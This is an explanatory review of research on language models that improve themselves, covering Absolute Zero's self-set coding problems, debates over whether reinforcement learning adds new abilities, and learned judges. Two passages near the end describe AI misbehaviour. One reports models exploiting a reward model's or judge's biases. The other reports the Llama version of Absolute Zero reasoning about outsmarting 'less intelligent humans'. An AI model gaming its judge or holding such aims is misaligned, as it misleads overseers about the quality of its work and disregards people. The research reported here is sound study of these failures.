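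Feedback is the main difficulty with language. Predicting the next word of existing text gives a reliable score, but it rewards a model only for matching the text. Human ratings reflect what people want but come from outside the system. Developers can train a reward model to imitate the raters and include it in the system, but the agent may then learn to exploit the reward model's errors. Schaul concludes that none of these is enough. He proposes that agents play many narrow "language games", such as debates or negotiations, each with its own rules and score. A reliable score is easier to write for one such game than for language as a whole, though someone or something still has to choose which games are worth playing.

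His most concrete example is an agent that proves theorems, invents lemmas to help with harder theorems, and has Lean check every proof, until it eventually proves the Riemann hypothesis. The AI proof of November 2026 doesn't test this idea, because the model behind it had learned from human mathematics.

### Absolute Zero

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, got their feedback from Python. A single language model sets programming problems and learns to solve them. Each problem comes from a program, an input and the resulting output. For a program that doubles a number and adds 1, the input 3 gives the output 7. The system then hides one of the three parts:

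- In **deduction**, the model sees the program and the input and has to predict the output.
- In **abduction**, it sees the program and the output and has to find an input that works.
- In **induction**, it sees several inputs with their outputs and a short description, and has to write the program. Python tests its answer on further inputs that it hasn't seen.

For the first two kinds of problem, a round of training goes like this:

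1. The system shows the model some of its earlier problems and asks for a different one. The model writes a program and an input.
2. Python runs the program twice. The system discards the problem if the program crashes, uses forbidden packages or gives two different outputs. Otherwise the output completes the problem.
3. The model tries to solve the problem, and Python checks its answer.
4. Training makes responses more likely if they earned more than the average for the same role and kind of problem.

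For induction, the model takes a program from an earlier problem and writes new inputs and a description.

The model also gets a reward for setting good problems. It attempts each problem several times, and if *s* is the share of attempts that succeed, the reward is 1 − *s*, or 0 if all or none succeed. The reward for a problem it solves in two of eight attempts is 0.75. This is meant to keep the problems at the right level, as an equally strong opponent does in Go. The reward is highest for problems the model rarely solves (0.875 for one success in eight), although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty.

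They tested the resulting models on three sets of coding problems and six sets of mathematics problems written by people. All the models below are seven-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, Alibaba's open language model.

| Model | Human-written training problems | Coding | Mathematics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Coder, before training | | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| Absolute Zero, from Qwen Coder | 0 | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
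| Absolute Zero, from ordinary Qwen | 0 | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| ORZ, from ordinary Qwen | 57,000 | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| CodeR1-12k | 12,000 | 61.3 | 33.5 | 47.4 |
| PRIME-Zero | 484,000 | 37.2 | 45.8 | 41.5 |

The best version of Absolute Zero beat ORZ, the best model trained on human-written problems, by 1.8 points, but the two started from different base models. When both started from ordinary Qwen, ORZ was ahead by the same 1.8 points. The safer conclusion is that the self-made problems worked about as well as the human-written ones. Most surprisingly, the Coder version gained 15 points in mathematics after practising only on code, while models trained on human-written coding problems gained less than one point on average.

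### What "zero data" leaves out

The loop started from a single program that returned its input unchanged, and Zhao and colleagues say it could have started without it. But "zero data" refers only to this stage of training. Alibaba had already trained Qwen on an enormous amount of human text and code, and Absolute Zero relied on that training from the first step. A language model with random parameters would produce gibberish, and Python would reject nearly all of it, so the model would have almost nothing to learn from.

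The gains also depended heavily on the starting model. Versions of Qwen Coder with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points, while Meta's Llama 3.1, which started out much weaker, gained 3.2. When the team trained the model only to solve problems, not to set them, the average fell by just 1.4 points. Most of the improvement therefore came from practice on problems the pretrained model could already set. Absolute Zero shows that a model can improve without further human problems, but it gives little evidence of how far a learner could get from rules alone.

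### Learnable information

Loops of this kind often stall or collapse after a few rounds. In *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) mention problem-setters that drift towards trivial programs and several systems whose performance peaked early and then declined. They add in their conference slides that this kind of training isn't really self-play, because the setter's gain isn't the solver's loss. The two roles therefore have no equilibrium to approach, and the process is more like a student writing their own curriculum.

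They argue that the loop keeps working only while the problems it produces contain more and more learnable information. This is the structure that a model can pick up and reuse, given its number of parameters and the computation it can spend on an answer. Problems the model has already mastered contain little of this information, and so do problems far beyond the model, which look like noise. They measure the information as epiplexity, which they estimate from how much a model's predictions improve as it trains on the problems.

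Liu and colleagues applied this to Absolute Zero's three kinds of problem. Induction problems contained much more learnable information than the other two kinds, and stronger models set problems that contained more of it. The measured amount rose and then fell as solvers got larger, perhaps because the largest ones memorized the problems instead of learning the patterns in them. When the team ran the self-play loop, the amount varied widely from round to round with no steady increase, while the solver got worse and the problems became more alike.

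They propose three changes:

- The problem-setter and the checker should improve along with the solver, for example by turning the solver's better answers into new problems.
- The model should get more parameters, or more computation per answer, as the problems become richer.
- The system should look for outside documents that suit what the model can't yet do, and build problems from them.

Liu and colleagues don't test any of these changes. Their experiments are small and don't show whether the swings caused the decline or merely accompanied it. They also acknowledge that some learnable information may be useless for the task.

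They justify the third change partly by saying that a closed loop is bounded by the information already in the system. This is the axiom-ceiling argument stated in terms of information, and it is no more decisive here than it was for AlphaZero, which was bounded in the same way. By their own account, computation can turn what looks like noise into something a model can learn. A better reason to bring in documents is that they can improve coverage by suggesting problems the model would never have thought of.

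### Does training add abilities or only reliability?

Absolute Zero's solver learns by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model samples several answers to a problem, a program checks them, and training makes the correct ones more likely. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* whether this training teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally.

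Their test gives each model many attempts at each problem. The score, pass@*k*, is the share of problems that the model solves at least once in *k* tries. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each try, it solves it within *k* tries with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A model that is right 1% of the time has a 92% chance of finding the answer within 256 tries.

Suppose a model solves problem A in 20% of its attempts and problem B in 2%. After training, it solves A in 80% and never solves B. Its average success rate on a single attempt has risen from 11% to 40%. With 256 attempts at each problem, though, the original model would almost certainly solve both and the trained one only A.

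Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, coding and questions about images. The trained models scored higher with one attempt, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion parameters scored about nine points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts. In a separate training run, the single-attempt score rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while the score for 256 attempts fell.

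Lucky guesses could produce the same result in mathematics, so the team read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. In one set of school mathematics problems, the original model had reasoned correctly at least once on 24 of 25 such problems. Guessing is also unlikely to explain the result in coding, where an answer has to pass a series of tests. The team concluded that current methods do not take a model beyond what it could originally do, although training on a stronger model's written reasoning does.

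### Problems that nobody has solved yet

The usual training method makes it clear why this might happen. It compares each answer's reward *r* with the average for the same problem, and divides by the standard deviation *σ*:

*A* = (*r* − average) / *σ*

If two of eight answers are correct, each correct one gets a score of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, so training favours the correct ones. If all eight are wrong, every answer gets 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) addressed this by giving the model worked solutions to 20 hard problems before each of three rounds of training. Across five models, this raised the average score for 256 attempts by 9.8 points, while ordinary training lowered it by 0.5. But the solutions came from a teacher, so the models weren't learning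 only from their own work.

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained a model without a teacher. They invented a programming language for puzzles about sorting robots, so the model could not have seen any solutions. It solved none of the test puzzles in 128 attempts, and ordinary training produced no improvement. The team then gave partial credit for each test that a program passed, and later switched back to rewarding only fully correct programs. Fewer than 1% of the programs were correct for about 450 steps, and then the share rose sharply to nearly 100%. In another experiment, models trained on simulations of bouncing balls did well on harder and combined versions, but poorly when a problem needed a different kind of solution.

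Mixing in easier tasks is another way to get training started, besides partial credit. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) reports that this let a model solve harder tasks that it couldn't solve at first.

In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small model from scratch, so they knew all of its training data. The model learned rules for rewriting strings of letters, and then had to reduce long strings to a single letter within a limited amount of text. On the harder problems, applying one rule at a time takes too much text. Before RL post-training, the model solved none of the 32 hardest problems in 1,024 attempts. Afterward, it could solve such problems reliably within 16 attempts.

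The researchers could check every step, so they could see how the model did this. Suppose the rules turn "ae" into "c" and "bc" into "a". The string "bae" becomes "bc" and then "a". Late in training, the model began going straight from "bae" to "a". This shortcut follows from the rules, like the Go-Moku tactic that Minton's program learned, but nobody had shown it to the model. The model needed such shortcuts to finish in the space allowed. The team found a similar effect in a pretrained language model that learned to simplify logic circuits.

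### The latest results

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a model got right only after training, and found that the original model could solve all of them when allowed 64 attempts at each. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that training reduced the share of problems solved within 64 attempts from 66.7% to 63.3%, but the test had only 30 problems, so the difference is a single problem.

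*AuXSpec* (2026) provides stronger evidence on the other side. It describes a model that writes precise specifications of what a program should do. With up to 256 attempts, the trained model solved 33 problems that its starting model couldn't and missed only one that the starting model solved. *KARL* (2026) reports that a trained search agent did better with two attempts than the original did with 16, although 16 attempts are too few to settle the question.

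Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked at where the improvement comes from. They had an original model write solutions to competition problems, but used the trained model's next word, or piece of a word, in the roughly 4% of cases where the two models' first choices differed. This combination raised the single-attempt score from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the trained model's 19.3%. Making the original model begin with "Alright" achieved about a third of the full gain. With 256 attempts, the combination solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model 61.4%. In this case, training had mostly changed a small share of the word choices, and the original model could already make the others.

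The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Ordinary training mainly makes a model more reliable at what it can already sometimes do. Training can also build new procedures, but this may take a long time, and the model needs some reward along the way, from partial credit or easier problems. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) similarly argues that training can combine skills a model already has, but that weak planning limits the model on unfamiliar problems. Most of these experiments used models far smaller than the leading ones.

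The dispute also depends on what counts as an ability. Yue and colleagues note that with an astronomical number of attempts, even random text would contain the correct answer. If that counted as ability, every model could already solve every problem, just as an untrained AlphaZero could play a perfect game by luck. The number of attempts measures how much search a model needs, so a model that needs two attempts instead of a million has meaningfully improved, even if the answer was always possible.

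### Learned judges

Nobody can write a program that checks whether an essay is good, so developers often use a language model as the judge. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers on systems that help to improve themselves. It cites work in which such judges agreed with people about 80% of the time but tended to favour longer answers and their own writing. A model that trains against the judge can learn to exploit these tendencies.

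Leo Gao and colleagues measured this effect in 2022. They used a large reward model in place of human raters, trained smaller reward models to imitate it, and then trained a language model to score well with the smaller ones. As training continued, the scores from the smaller models kept rising, but the large model's ratings of the same answers rose at first and then fell.

Another problem is that a model that judges its own work makes the same mistakes as judge and as author. Chen and colleagues describe research in which rewards based on a model's confidence reinforced the errors it was most sure of. In another experiment, models criticized and revised their own work for ten rounds, and their changes shrank by 55%. A single outside check in the third round led the models to make larger changes again.

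In Absolute Zero, the Llama version once wrote in its reasoning that the aim was to outsmart other machines and "less intelligent humans". Python's checks were exact but covered only the problems and the answers, so the reward could not discourage this.

### Where the loops work and where they stall

Chen and colleagues rank proof checkers as the most reliable source of feedback, followed by running code, learned judges, and finally a model's own confidence. They find that the strongest self-improvement comes from systems that use feedback near the top of this list, such as AlphaEvolve, though they call this a pattern in the literature and not a measured law. Researchers also seem to favour problems with reliable feedback. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) found that 69% of the 45 self-improving systems it examined worked towards something a machine can check, such as a test suite or a known answer.

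A reliable check doesn't guarantee progress. The survey cites a study of training on code in which the share of correct programs rose and then collapsed, sometimes almost to zero, although the checker was exact. Models that train repeatedly on their own text can also lose the rarer parts of what they learned. Chen and colleagues conclude that fully closed loops degrade and that nobody knows how much outside grounding is needed. AlphaZero is an exception if grounding means new data, because it trained only on its own games. It kept improving because the rules, rather than its own evaluations, determined who had won.

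Models are also still poor at writing lessons for themselves. In one benchmark, instructions written by people raised AI agents' success rate by 16.2 percentage points, while instructions written by language models made no measurable difference.

None of these checks can determine which problems are worth solving. Chen and colleagues point out that a loop can have a reliable judge and varied problems and still keep working on a question that no longer matters. Part of the choice can be tested by asking models to assess proposed research. When 12 leading models assessed 1,099 proposals reconstructed from conference submissions, they were consistently too optimistic about whether the research was sound.
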